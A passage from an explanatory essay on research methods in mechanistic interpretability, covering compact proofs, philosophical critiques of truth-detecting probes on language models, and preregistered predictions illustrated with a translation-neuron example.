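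Their preferred way to test explanations is the compact proof, which turns an explanation into a guarantee of the model's accuracy. Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Checking it on every input takes 10,000 runs. If an explanation shows that only the difference between the numbers affects the output, 199 cases are enough. A wrong explanation would give a weak guarantee or none. Passing this test is much harder than sounding plausible, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for large models this way.

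Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation of their networks, and they doubt that a researcher should reject an explanation because its circuit has one more neuron than another's. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set the stricter aim of matching the model's activations at every stage as well as its outputs. They acknowledge that the field depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

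Philosophy has already changed some experiments. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Williams and colleagues report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first problem and used interventions to address the second. The example shows that asking what "belief" means can lead to a better experiment, although Williams and colleagues chose it to support their case, and researchers might have found the same faults without philosophers.

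### Predictions registered in advance

After many published findings in psychology failed to hold up, researchers began to register their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. That makes it harder to present a lucky match as a prediction. An engineer studying the translation neuron could do the same:

1. Write down both readings, "doctor" and "male", before testing any new sentences.
2. Prepare 100 sentences about female doctors and 100 about male nurses, all of which make the person's gender clear.
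3. State the result that each reading predicts. For "male", the neuron might have to be active in at least 90 of the sentences about nurses and at most 10 of those about doctors. For "doctor", the numbers would be reversed. Any other result counts against both.
4. Predict what suppressing the neuron will do to the translations, and how this will differ from suppressing a random neuron.
5. Run the test once and publish the result, including any other explanation that fits.

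Registering a prediction protects less in this field than in medicine, because an experiment on a network may take only seconds and a researcher could quietly run it first. It would be safer for one group to publish an explanation and another to choose the inputs that test it. Registration also can't make a vague claim precise or rule out a rival explanation that nobody has thought of.

Not all research should start with a prediction. Someone looking through a model's features for ideas has nothing to predict yet, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploration from its statistical requirements until the researcher presents an idea as a finding. Predictions that can fail are still useful. For example, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after its prediction about probes built from them mostly failed.
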